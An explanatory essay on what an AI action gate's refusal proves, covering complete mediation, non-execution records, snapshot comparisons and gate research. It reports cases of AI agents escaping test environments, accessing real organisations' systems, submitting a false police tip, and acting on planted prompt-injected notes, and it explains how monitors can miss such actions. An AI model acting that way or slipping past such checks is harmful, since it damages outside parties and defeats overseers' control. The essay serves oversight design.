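# Can an action gate certify that a blocked AI agent caused no effects?

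## What is an action gate, and what might a certificate of no effect claim?

An action gate is software that sits between an AI agent and its tools. It checks each action the agent proposes and allows, changes or refuses it before it runs. Companies use gates for agents that can spend money, delete files or send email. After a refusal, the company running the agent may want to assure a customer, auditor or regulator that the agent had no effect. Whether the refusal supports that assurance depends on what "no effect" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different claims.

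### How an agent acts

A current AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary programs. The model itself only produces text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its documentation page *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own."

An AI agent works in a loop. The developer's program sends the model the user's message and a list of the available tools, with the inputs each one takes. If the model needs a tool, it replies with a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments, such as the payee, amount and currency for a payment. The program reads the request, runs the operation and adds the output to the conversation. The model reads that output and either requests another tool or writes its final answer.

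A gate can act between the request and the operation, while the payment is still only text. Some tools don't give the developer that opportunity. Anthropic, for example, runs web searches on its own servers, and the search has usually finished by the time the developer's program receives the reply, so a gate inside that program would be too late to block it.

### Where the gate sits

The blog post *Agent guardrails, action gates, harnesses, and governance* (2026) distinguishes the action gate from the safeguards around it, such as guardrails, its term for filters on the text going into and out of the model. The gate checks whether the agent may take the requested action now, given its identity, permissions and task. The distinction matters because a reply can pass every text filter and still contain a request that would do serious harm.

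*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an open-source gate that works with 14 agent frameworks. A small library inside the agent's program holds each tool request from the model and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate server. The server extracts all the text from the arguments, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 known dangerous patterns, such as a destructive command hidden in a database query. It then checks the request against the operator's policies and returns one of three decisions.

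- **Allow.** The tool runs as it would have without the gate.
- **Refuse** ("block" in Aegis). The tool never receives the request, and the agent gets a refusal where it expected a result.
- **Escalate** ("pending" in Aegis). A person decides. The reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the warning signs, and clicks to allow or block. Meanwhile the agent stops completely, for up to five minutes.

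Gates differ in how they escalate. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the whole proposal, sends it to an approver and lets the agent work on other tasks in the meantime. If the approver rejects it, the agent receives the approver's reasons and can show them to the user. According to Anthropic, its programming agent, Claude Code, also lets a person who denies an action attach a comment, which the model receives as the reason, and the surrounding program enforces the permission rules regardless of what the model has read or concluded.

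In tests, Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues had assembled from known techniques. It also stopped 6 of 500 harmless requests, all six of them database queries that resembled an attack, and it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The attack result is less impressive than it looks because the gate's patterns also come from known techniques, and Yuan and colleagues concede that it may miss new variants. These figures measure only how well the gate decides. What a refusal achieves depends first on whether the agent has any other way to act, and Aegis offers no protection against requests that reach a tool without passing through its library.

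Security engineers call the missing condition complete mediation, which means that every action that can have an effect passes through the gate. Real installations vary widely in how fully they meet it. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, grades them by how the control software attaches to the agent. Software embedded in the agent's own program can stop a call before it runs. At the other end, the software only receives a report after the action is over, and Wang accepts that an operator with this setup cannot claim to have intercepted anything.

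### A refused payment

Payments make a convenient test case, because money leaves records. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, presents a gate named the Open Agent Passport and works through an agent that tries to charge $500 when its limit is $100 per transaction. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network addresses, would let this charge through if the payment service is on the permitted list. The gate compares the amount with the limit and denies it, and "the charge never executes". (Uchibeke founded the company that develops the gate.)

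Suppose a small firm has an accounts assistant that reads invoices and is allowed to pay up to $100 at a time. It reads a supplier's invoice and proposes a payment of $500. The gate blocks the payment, logs the refusal and returns the reason to the assistant, which passes it on to the clerk who set the task. An auditor then compares snapshots of the firm's account balances from before and after the run, a check called a state comparison, or state diff. The balances match exactly, and the firm asks the auditor to certify that the assistant had no effect.

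### Three claims the auditor could sign

The most modest claim is *non-execution*, meaning that the refused payment did not run. It covers only the one proposed action. Wang's system issues roughly this kind of certificate, a record labelled "non-execution proof", so that a blocked action leaves evidence. Formal work on gates, such as *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), includes the same idea in its definitions, under which a blocked action adds nothing to the history of effects.

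There is practical evidence that gates can do this much. Uchibeke's company invited the public to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 did, even though participants in several sessions had persuaded the model that a transfer was legitimate. This shows that a gate can block a transfer even after the model has been persuaded, but the strictest policy set the spending limit at zero, so the result is little evidence of how well the gate would judge harder cases.

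A log entry that reads "refused" does not prove that the action was not executed. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a proposed format for evidence about AI decisions, distinguishes between the decision, the delivery of the instruction, the execution, and the effect that someone observed afterwards. None of these establishes the next. For example, a gate can decide to block a payment, but the instruction can fail to reach the program that pays.

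The auditor might instead certify an *unchanged record*, meaning that the monitored data shows no change without an approved action to explain it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines this precisely: every difference between the two snapshots must match an action that someone approved and the system carried out, and every such action must match a difference. For the firm, this claim covers much more than the $500 payment. Suppose a program the assistant had started earlier moved $40 over a connection the gate does not watch. The claim of non-execution would still be true because the $500 payment did not run, but the claim of an unchanged record would be false because the balances fell by $40 without an approved action to explain it.

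The second claim is stronger than the first only if the snapshots would have shown the refused payment if it had gone through. If $500 had left the account and returned between snapshots, the balances would still match. The claim can also fail through no fault of the assistant, for instance when the bank deducts a fee that nobody entered as approved.

*Non-interference* is a stronger claim still. It means that an observer sees the same thing whatever the agent does. An observer is any person, program or machine outside the agent whose view the claim covers. In the clean case, the payment is refused and the balances are identical, but the clerk reads the assistant's message about the refusal and telephones the supplier to ask for more time. The clerk would not have called if the assistant had proposed nothing, so non-interference towards the supplier fails, even though the claims of non-execution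 and an unchanged record still hold. The formal definition covers everything the agent might have done, including runs that never took place, as well as the run the auditor examined.

For an observer who can see the balances, non-interference rules out both the $500 payment and the stray $40. It also rules out authorised work. An approved payment of $80 leaves the record "unchanged" in the sense above, because the approval explains the difference, but the assistant has still made the supplier $80 richer. An assistant that satisfied non-interference towards everybody would be useless, so the claim makes sense only for chosen observers or with stated exceptions.

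### A refusal is an event too

The gate's answer also affects later steps. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate that requires a mathematical proof with every action. If the proof fails, nothing runs, but the agent receives the reason and can correct the request or change its plan. *PACE* (2026), another gate design, records a blocked call as not executed and uses that record to update the information on which it judges the agent's next proposal.

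*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured how much the gate's answer to a blocked call matters by comparing bare refusals with refusals that included feedback, across five models. After bare refusals, agents often tried again. The small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions after bare refusals, and 144 for 104 with feedback. Across all five models, feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. It also helped agents supply what a refused request had lacked, such as the user's confirmation, and get the request through on a later attempt. This happened for 5.5% of denied actions after bare refusals and 9.1% with feedback, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). Overall task success also rose, from 68.9% to 70.9%, but that could well be chance.

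So the content of a refusal affected which actions ran later. None of the refused calls ran, but anyone watching the later actions would still have seen a difference.

### No effect on whom?

For each observer in the payment example, the table compares what they would find after the refused proposal with what they would have found if the assistant had proposed nothing. The results differ greatly between observers. The table leaves out the clerk's telephone call.

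| Observer | After the refused proposal | With no proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor comparing balances | Matching balances | Matching balances |
| Supplier checking its own bank account | No payment | No payment |
| Security officer reading the gate's log | An entry with payee, amount and refusal | No entry |
| Clerk who set the task | A message about the refusal | No such message |
| Reviewer, if the gate escalates before refusing | The full proposal on a screen | Nothing to review |

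Judging only by these two courses of events, the assistant made no difference to the auditor or the supplier but clearly affected the other three. "The assistant had no effect" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies which observers and effects count. The firm may reasonably decide not to count its own log entries, since it installed the gate partly to get them. It might decide otherwise if the refused request contained a customer's medical details and the log went to an outside contractor. Aegis, for example, keeps the full arguments of blocked calls in its audit trail.

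*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sets a related requirement. A statement about an agent can be checked only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" and "The assistant had no effect" specify none of these. A much narrower claim could meet the requirement, such as that no payment above $100 was made from the assistant's account on a given day, under version 3 of the payments policy, judged against the bank's own complete list of transactions.

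Operators are tempted to sign the larger certificate partly because of how systems keep their records. Abak complains that audit logs often record the decision, the execution and the observed result as a single event. An operator who sees "blocked" beside the $500 payment can easily take it as proof that nothing happened, and close the case without checking for other routes to the money or asking what the clerk did next. More operators will soon have such logs, because the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically, from December 2027 for one group of uses and August 2028 for another. As Zhao points out, the Act does not specify which records are enough to establish which claim.

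## What does a gate prove about an action it refuses?

A log entry that reads "blocked" shows that the action was not executed only if we assume that nothing else the agent can reach carried it out. Security engineers spelled out this assumption in the early 1970s, when they were concerned with untrusted users of shared computers.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a machine and write their own programs for it, and it had to assume that some of them might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building the machine around a *reference monitor*. The monitor checks every attempt by a running program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do, including whether the user may write or only read. An action gate does the same for an agent's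 tool requests.

Anderson required that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough to analyse and test, exhaustively if need be. The claim that a refused action, such as the firm's $500 payment, did not execute depends most on the second condition, which amounts to complete mediation.

1. The gate did not pass the payment on to the payment tool.
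2. No payment by the assistant can take place unless the gate passes it on.
3. So the payment did not take place.

The log supports step 1 but contains nothing about step 2, which depends on how the firm has set up its accounts, passwords and network connections. An auditor can check step 2 only by examining that setup. Without step 2, the refusal shows that the payment did not go through the gate, but it could have been made another way. Anderson's other two conditions protect step 1. If the assistant could alter the gate or its log, or if the gate were too large for anyone to find its bugs, the log might list a payment as blocked when it had gone through.

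Anderson wanted the check to apply even to the operating system. Many computers of the period restricted what users' programs could touch in memory but often didn't restrict the operating system. In the successful attacks Anderson analysed, the user's program, or the operating system acting for it, reached something the user had no right to. Agents have a similar weak point, because a tool can do a great deal after the gate approves the request to start it. The stray $40 in the earlier example left the firm's account this way.

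In the older literature, engineers certify the mechanism. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines "certify" as checking that a protection mechanism is accurate, correct and complete. By that definition, an auditor would first certify the firm's gate and its surroundings, and could then rely on individual refusals.

Some recent designs for AI agents state this condition explicitly. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes a broker, its version of a gate, and makes no claim about effects that can bypass it. If a gate checks a payment and then calls the bank separately, circumstances can change in between. The design therefore requires a single-use permit for that exact payment. Either the system uses up the permit in the same indivisible step in which the bank accepts the payment, or the bank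 itself redeems the permit before it acts. If a bank required such a permit for everything the assistant sent, a refused payment would fail whichever route it took, because every payment has to pass through the bank. This would need the bank's cooperation.

### A refusal as a step that does nothing

*What Can Be Enforced?*, by Shawn Ray of Carnegie Mellon University, gives a mathematical model of a gate. The agent proposes a stream of actions, each with a type and some data, such as a transfer with a recipient and an amount. For each proposal, the gate takes as input the effects so far, the proposed action and any scores from a judge, which may be a language model that rates how likely the action is to break a rule. The gate then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another.

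The *committed trace* is what the system carries out as a result. It contains each allowed action as the agent proposed it, and replaces each blocked action with a "no-op", a step that does nothing, written ⊥. Ray deletes every ⊥ to obtain the effects. With the firm's limit of $100 per payment, a short run might look like this.

| Agent proposes | Gate decides | Committed trace | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
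| Pay supplier A $80 | Allow | Pay A $80 | Pay A $80 |
| Pay supplier B $500 | Block | ⊥ | |
| Pay supplier C $60 | Allow | Pay C $60 | Pay C $60 |

A policy in this model is a rule about the whole sequence of effects. One of Ray's examples caps the total that an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. The firm's limit applies only to single payments, so the gate would refuse a $500 payment but could then approve five payments of $100 to the same supplier. Non-execution would still be true of the refused payment, even though the supplier had received $500 in total.

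Ray calls a gate *sound* if, whatever the agent proposes, the effects never reach a point where they have already broken the policy. A gate is *transparent* if it leaves every compliant sequence unchanged. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a gate that blocks everything is sound. Ray proves that a gate can have both properties only if violations of the policy show up at a definite moment and the gate's memory can keep track of what the policy needs. Fred Schneider had established the first of these limits for program monitors in 2000. A rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment doesn't meet the first condition. Once the gate allows the payment, it cannot take the money back if no confirmation comes. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed.

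Complete mediation is an assumption of the model, so the committed trace contains only effects that the gate allowed. The model therefore excludes payments made by any other route, even though they can still occur in the firm.

The model also assumes that a refusal does nothing, because it defines ⊥ that way. Ray notes that this definition leaves out how long a block takes, who can see it, what it changes in memory, which retries follow and what it does to counters. At the firm, other invoices may wait while a reviewer considers the $500 payment. The clerk sees the refusal, which also stays in the assistant's conversation, and the assistant may try again. If the payment service limits how many requests the assistant may make per hour, a refused request might count toward that limit. The soundness theorem is still useful for establishing whether the policy held, but it can't show that a refusal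 affected nobody, because it starts from the assumption that a refusal does nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the gate gets correct answers to the questions in its policy. A program can compute whether a transfer exceeds a cap, but deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement. Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were the goals of attacks. When Ray set the thresholds so that the judges would miss at most 5% of violations, every judge blocked everything. With the target at 10%, Gemma-2-9B still blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. A wrongly refused action did not run, so a judge's mistakes do not affect non-execution, but they do affect what anyone can infer about the actions that the gate let through.

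### What the agent does next

A refusal may lead an agent to do something it would never have done otherwise, such as the repeated calls that *LEANGUARD* counted after bare refusals. Ray proves that records of the agent running without a gate are not enough to determine what it will do after a refusal.

The proof uses two imaginary systems, each with two steps. Without a gate, they behave identically, and the judge is equally accurate on both. When a gate blocks the first step, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Someone with only ungated records, however many, cannot tell which system they have, so they cannot work out how much intervention it will take to keep it safe.

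Ray then looked for the effect in a real agent, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The agent ran 949 test episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates. An attacker had planted instructions in some of the material it read.

| | No gate | Strict gate | Lighter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of calls blocked | none | 78% | 12% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 45 of 949 | 4 of 949 | 30 of 949 |
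| User's task completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate clearly reduced attacks by refusing most of what the agent tried to do. The lighter gate's improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

A further comparison matched 389 tasks one by one. With the strict gate, 34 attacks that had succeeded without a gate now failed, but 5 that had failed now succeeded. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. Ray takes the new successes as proof that refusals changed the agent's course. However, language models can vary from run to run even with the same set-up, so some of the 22 may have nothing to do with the gate. The mathematical result does not depend on these new successes.

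Blocking an action can change the rest of the run, so a firm that wants to predict how its assistant will behave under the gate has to test it under the gate. Ray recommends that developers report whether the agent can see a block, and run the same tasks with and without the gate to find out what changes.

### Checking that a denied action left nothing behind

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026), of the company AlphaBitCore, try to give third parties a way to check that an action was not executed. They start from regulated finance, where a firm may have to show that the actions it denied had no side effects.

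In their design, the planner, which is the AI agent, can only propose actions. A gateway allows or denies each proposal and signs its decision. An *effector* carries out the allowed actions, and no other component can make a lasting change. A recorder logs each event, using digital signatures and hashes (short fingerprints computed from data) so that anyone can detect a later alteration. A validator program then checks the finished log against a set of rules, and the system issues a certificate if the log passes.

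Under the rule for refusals, every event after a denial on the same branch of the log must show no effect and no change to data. In Rhodes and Kang's example, an agent is asked to look up two weeks of prices for a stock and then tries to place an order with a broker. The gateway denies the order. If the log later shows a change to the trading account on that branch, the validator rejects the log. Even a small leftover, such as a cache entry, violates the rule.

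If the accounts assistant learns that $500 is too much and requests $80 instead, which the gate approves, the log can pass only if the system records the $80 payment on its own branch. Recording it separately is reasonable because the gate approved it, but the payment then counts as unrelated to the refusal under the certificate, even if the refusal caused it.

Rhodes and Kang distinguish the rule from the guarantee they want. A program can check the rule by reading the log. The guarantee, which they call "null effect on deny", is that the denied branch left no lasting change in the real system. If an effect goes unrecorded, the log can satisfy the rule even though the guarantee fails. For example, if the order had reached the broker without being logged, only another source, such as the broker's own records, could have revealed it. Rhodes and Kang classify such a case as an incomplete record,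 which they treat as a separate kind of failure and not as an exception to the rule.

Their main theorem sets a limit on how often the validator can accept a log when one of the system's guarantees is false. In simplified form:

*chance of a false acceptance ≤ chance of a forged signature + chance of a hash collision + chance of an unrecorded effect + chance of an undeclared input + chance of a clock error*

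A hash collision is a pair of different pieces of data with the same fingerprint, which would let an attacker swap one for the other. Good cryptography makes forgeries and collisions extremely unlikely, as long as nobody has stolen the signing keys. Undeclared inputs and clock errors matter mainly for reconstructing a run afterwards. An attacker can defeat the guarantee about refused actions only by breaking the cryptography or keeping the effect out of the log, so in practice the guarantee is about as strong as the assurance that the log is complete.

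Rhodes and Kang reduce that assurance to conditions about credentials, meaning the passwords and keys that allow a program to act.

- Every lasting change within the system's declared boundary requires the effector's credentials, and nobody else's credentials will work.
- Before making a change, the effector must send an event to the recorder and receive a sealed acknowledgement.
- The recorder's signing key is safe.

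If these conditions hold, every lasting change has an earlier log entry. An auditor can then investigate complete mediation by asking who holds which keys. At the firm, the clerk presumably also has a login to the bank, so the auditor would need to establish that the assistant cannot use it. A leaked password breaks the conditions, and better cryptography does not restore them. As Rhodes and Kang acknowledge, the chance of an unrecorded effect depends on how well the operator manages its credentials.

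In a prototype on a single machine, the checks added only about 2.7 milliseconds to each run. This increased the time for a single quick action by 65.9%, from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, and the time for a batch of 50 running in parallel by 4.4%. For comparison, the decision itself took 1.1 milliseconds, though a more complicated policy would take longer.

Rhodes and Kang also injected changes that skipped the gateway and altered logs, with 10,000 trials of each, and the validator rejected all of them. They point out that it does so by construction. A bypass in these trials left an event in the log without a valid approval, which is what the validator checks for. The trials could not measure the more worrying case, in which the bypass leaves no event, because the validator reads only the log.

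"Null effect" also means only that there were no lasting changes inside a boundary that the operator declares. A refusal notice that makes the clerk pick up the telephone does not count as a lasting change. The analysis also excludes physical side channels outside the boundary, which carry information through things like power use.

### What a non-execution record attests

If a log listed only completed actions, an auditor looking for the $500 payment would find no entry and could not tell whether the gate had blocked it, the assistant had never proposed it, or the logging had failed. Wang's "non-execution proof" addresses this problem. The system closes every action with a record whose type shows whether the action was executed, partly executed, still pending or not executed.

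The record can include the decision, the policy behind it, the people responsible and their approvals, as well as where the action would have gone and whose account it would have used. A fingerprint of the contents makes later changes detectable, and the system can recompute the decision from the stored data to check that it matches. The firm's record would document that the control system evaluated this payment under this policy, refused it and closed the case without evidence that the payment ran.

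The strength of a non-execution proof depends on whether the control system could have stopped the action or only received a report afterwards, so Wang labels every action accordingly. Some labels cover actions on which separate control software made and enforced the decision, and others cover actions that the agent's own platform ran without any firm checkpoint. Readers need the label because two records could both be titled "non-execution proof" even if one came from the component that blocked a payment and the other from a report imported the next day.

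Wang's figures also show that an intact record can be incomplete. For each action, the system calculates what fraction of the expected receipts arrived from the stages around a tool call, such as checks before and after the tool runs. The average was 0.516 across 96 test runs on four types of platform, yet all the records were stable and ready to replay. The average is low partly by design, because the tests included platforms that report only after the event. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has changed the record since the system sealed it, but not that every expected receipt arrived.

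Missing evidence is especially awkward when the gate has approved an action and the connection then fails. The firm's program sends the bank an $80 payment and gets no reply. The payment may or may not have gone through, and if the program tries again, the supplier may be paid twice. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for controlling what agents do on a user's behalf, lets the system release the permission or issue a replacement only if it has a valid, single-use "no-effect certificate" for that specific attempt and a barrier at the provider prevents the old request from taking effect later. If evidence is missing, the system must report the record as incomplete and may not treat the gap as proof that nothing happened. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* similarly keeps the outcome "indeterminate" if the system cannot find out how a request ended after a timeout.

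The agent's own statement does not supply the missing evidence. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (2026) describes control software that looks for evidence of an outside effect by reading the state back from the affected system, and does not accept a model's statement, or even a provider's acknowledgement, as verification. If the accounts assistant tells the clerk that no money moved, that may well be true, but the assistant's only basis for saying so is the refusal that the auditor is trying to assess.

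A non-execution record also covers only the attempt that was refused. The same payment may come up again tomorrow under a different policy, or another part of the system may have broader permissions. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* limits the agent to permissions that every relevant level grants, including the user, the organisation and the workflow, and no level can restore a permission that an earlier one denied. Without a rule like that, a refusal shows that the payment did not run on this attempt, but not that the next attempt will be blocked.

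### Mediation in practice

The arguments so far depend on operators knowing which routes are open to an agent. In 2026, several operators discovered they had been wrong about those routes, in some cases for months.

Anthropic tests the hacking abilities of its Claude models by asking them to break into fictional targets inside an environment meant to be sealed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents in which the environment had a live internet connection, although the model was told there was none. The models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data.

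Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the environments had known about the connection. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic began searching on 23 July, prompted by a disclosure from OpenAI, and found all three incidents the next day. Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

The search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. Anthropic reported it in September, along with the results of a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts, which found no others of similar or worse severity.

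Suppose an auditor had certified in May that none of these tests had affected an outside system. The auditor could have cited the design of the environment, the instructions to the model and the absence of complaints. The certificate would still have been false, and the people best placed to correct it did not know about the effects.

These incidents are evidence about mediation, and they do not show that gates fail when they are in the path. Anthropic had deliberately run the tests without the safeguards it ships with its released models. It later found that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the incidents it first reported, and that the classifiers that block dangerous actions in products like Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that relies on the agent's account of the situation can repeat the agent's mistakes. One that reviews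 transcripts afterwards would have missed one incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's agents got out of a restricted environment again in September, despite security upgrades that followed an earlier escape.

A route may be left open on purpose. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute intentionally gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In a case like this, complete mediation would require a gate to check each action on the connection, because the connection itself is intended.

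Even complete mediation would not have stopped every unintended action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models doing things they should not have done on real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified each agency. In a test on 18 July, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

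Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that these instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A gate that enforced exactly these instructions on every action could have allowed the false tip and recorded it as approved. There would then have been no refusal to certify and no action that bypassed the gate.

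The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than two months after the model sent it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

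## What can logs and before-and-after comparisons show?

An auditor can look for effects in the systems an agent might have changed, as the Philadelphia police did with the false tip. The auditor lists what changed there and checks each change against the log. Because this doesn't assume that the gate handled every action, it can expose a payment that bypassed the gate, but only if someone chose to monitor the account it came from and the log is sound.

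### Matching changes to approvals

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, by Alfredo Metere of the company Enclawed, turns the claim of an unchanged record into a test. The auditor chooses the data to monitor and takes a snapshot before the run, s₀, and another after it, s₁. The test then compares two lists:

- **D = delta(s₀, s₁)**, the changes between the two snapshots.
- **S**, the actions that the log records as approved and successfully executed.

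Metere reduces each entry to an operation and its target, such as "pay, supplier A", and keeps duplicates, so two payments to supplier A count as two entries. The run passes if D and S contain exactly the same entries. Metere calls this a *biconditional*, meaning "if and only if", because the match must hold in both directions. Rhodes and Kang use only the log to check denied actions, whereas Metere also examines the data the agent could have altered.

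Suppose the firm's gate approves $80 for supplier A and $60 for supplier C, and refuses $500 for supplier B. The log contains the request for B and its denial, but B does not appear in S because S contains only executed actions. The table shows what the auditor would find if everything went well and if something went wrong.

| What happened | D: payments that left the account | S: approved and executed | Result |
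|---|---|---|---|
| Everything went as logged | A, C | A, C | Pass |
| The refused payment went out by another route | A, B, C | A, C | Fail |
| Someone added a false entry for C to the log | A | A, C | Fail |
| The bank silently dropped the payment to C | A | A, C | Fail |
| The payment approved for C went to supplier E | A, E | A, C | Fail |

A pass is useful evidence that the refused payment did not go through by another route. The log alone could not rule that out, but if $500 had left the monitored account for supplier B, D would have contained an extra entry. A failure is harder to interpret because a false log entry and a payment the bank dropped produce the same two lists. The auditor would have to ask the bank which happened.

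The result also depends on what the auditor takes a snapshot of. If the gate approved two payments to supplier A, the account balance would show a single drop, which the auditor could not match to two log entries. The bank's list of transactions would show both payments. It would also show money that left the account and came back during the run, which comparing balances would miss.

Metere designed the test to decide how much freedom to give an agent's "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that the agent loads for particular jobs. By default, a person must approve every action that the system cannot undo by itself. A skill that passes the test in a series of hostile trial runs can take such actions without approval each time, provided it has declared them. The system then repeats the comparison during real sessions and stops any session in which the lists differ. The unexplained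 change has already happened by then, so the test can only limit further damage.

### How well does the matching work?

Metere's company makes the system he tested. In his first experiment, two, four or eight simulated agents took turns reading and irreversibly changing a set of 10, 50 or 200 files, and the gate approved everything they proposed. Of the 27,000 runs, 5,400 had no faults. Halfway through each of the others, Metere injected one of the four faults from the table. The test flagged every faulty run and no others.

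This perfect score follows almost entirely from the definitions. Each injected fault puts an entry in one list that has no matching entry in the other, so the lists cannot match, however many files or agents there are. The experiment confirms that the software builds and compares the lists correctly, but it is weak evidence about a working office, because every fault affected a file that the snapshots covered and the simulation had no colleagues or outside services changing the same files.

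In the second, less artificial experiment, language models from ten families wrote 4,908 legitimate and 4,816 adversarial payloads for two real messaging services, Discord and Telegram. An unprotected system blocked no payloads. Metere's open-source runtime, which combines the matching test with an audit log and a scanner for sensitive data, caught 76.3% of the adversarial payloads and flagged no legitimate ones. The full deployment, which adds a monitor of the agent's behaviour, caught 80.2% and wrongly flagged 0.6%. Because both protected systems combined several safeguards, we can't tell from these figures how much the matching test contributed.

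Metere attributes the misses to the attacking models, some of which refused to write an attack or wrote a malformed or harmless request. These attempts stayed in the total. He reports that every payload that did contain one of the four faults was detected. That may well be true, but it again measures the test against the faults it was designed to find. The full deployment also caught about 190 more adversarial payloads than the open-source runtime. If the runtime had already caught every fault, the behaviour monitor must have been responding to something outside the four categories.

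### What a match leaves open

The test doesn't compare amounts or contents. If the gate approved $80 for supplier A and the bank paid out $800, both lists would still contain "pay, supplier A" and the run would pass. Metere acknowledges this and recommends a separate check on contents. An auditor can easily check payments by comparing the amounts. To check an email or an edited file, the auditor would need to know the exact text that was approved.

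An exact match between an account and a gate's log would not show that a payment was proper. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) planted misleading material in the files, tools and messages that commercial agents read while working in simulated offices. In one case, an agent was reconciling a shop's refunds when it read a planted note claiming that an earlier refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, the amount and the payee against genuine records, issued another refund of $3,612.59 and listed it in its report. If a gate had approved that refund, the log would have matched the account exactly.

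Metere lists three further limits. An agent that only reads data changes nothing in the snapshots, so if it leaks what it read through a covert channel (a path not meant for communication), neither list will show the leak. D also includes any changes somebody else makes after the first snapshot but before the agent starts work. If somebody else acts on the same target as the agent, the lists can match for the wrong reason. For example, the bank might drop the assistant's approved payment to supplier A, and the clerk might then pay the bill by hand after hearing from the supplier. The auditor would find one payment and one approval, although the assistant's payment never ran.

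The snapshots also cover only the data that somebody thought to include. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents from the software company ServiceNow on 729 office tasks, such as creating a record or looking up a figure. A program inspected the platform before and after each task, but it checked only that the requested result was there, so it could miss any other changes.

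The researchers therefore went back over every request to change data in about 5,800 runs. Some runs used an agent that wrote its own terminal commands, and others used one limited to a fixed set of tools.

| | Terminal agent | Agent with fixed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Created a duplicate when asked for a single record | 2 of 200 tasks | None |
| Tried to change data when asked only for information | 9 of 465 tasks | 2 of 466 tasks |

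The checking program had scored one of the two duplicates as a success, because it tested only whether a matching record existed. In the clearest case of an unrequested change, the task was to read the access token for a news feed, and three of the four models tried to replace the token instead. These rates are low, but the tasks were short and simple. Bechard and colleagues expect side effects to matter more on systems where one change triggers others.

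Their audit also has a weakness, because it covers what the agents requested and how the platform replied, but not the platform's resulting state. A reply can be misleading, as it was on tasks that required acting as another user. The terminal agent received a success code, but the switch never took effect because it depended on browser cookies. The researchers also had to leave out agents that worked through a web browser, since a recorded click that submits a form looks the same as one that opens a menu. An auditor would therefore want both the requests and the resulting state, and the record of that state would need to cover more than the requested result.

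### Changed since the start, or changed by the agent?

Comparing snapshots shows what changed during the run. To certify the assistant's effects, the auditor needs to know what changed because of the assistant, which can be more or less than the snapshots show. Suppose the firm's account starts the day at $10,000.

| What happens | Balance at the end | Balance if the firm had no assistant | Change during the day | Effect of having the assistant |
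|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rent goes out by standing order | $8,800 | $8,800 | −$1,200 | None |
| The clerk leaves a $500 invoice to the assistant, and the gate refuses the payment | $10,000 | $9,500 | None | +$500 |

The rent is a change that the assistant did not cause. The assistant did affect the unpaid invoice, even though nothing changed. Without the assistant, the clerk would have paid the supplier by hand that day, so the supplier is still waiting for $500 that it would otherwise have had. The snapshots match exactly, as they would if there had never been an invoice, so comparing them cannot reveal this effect.

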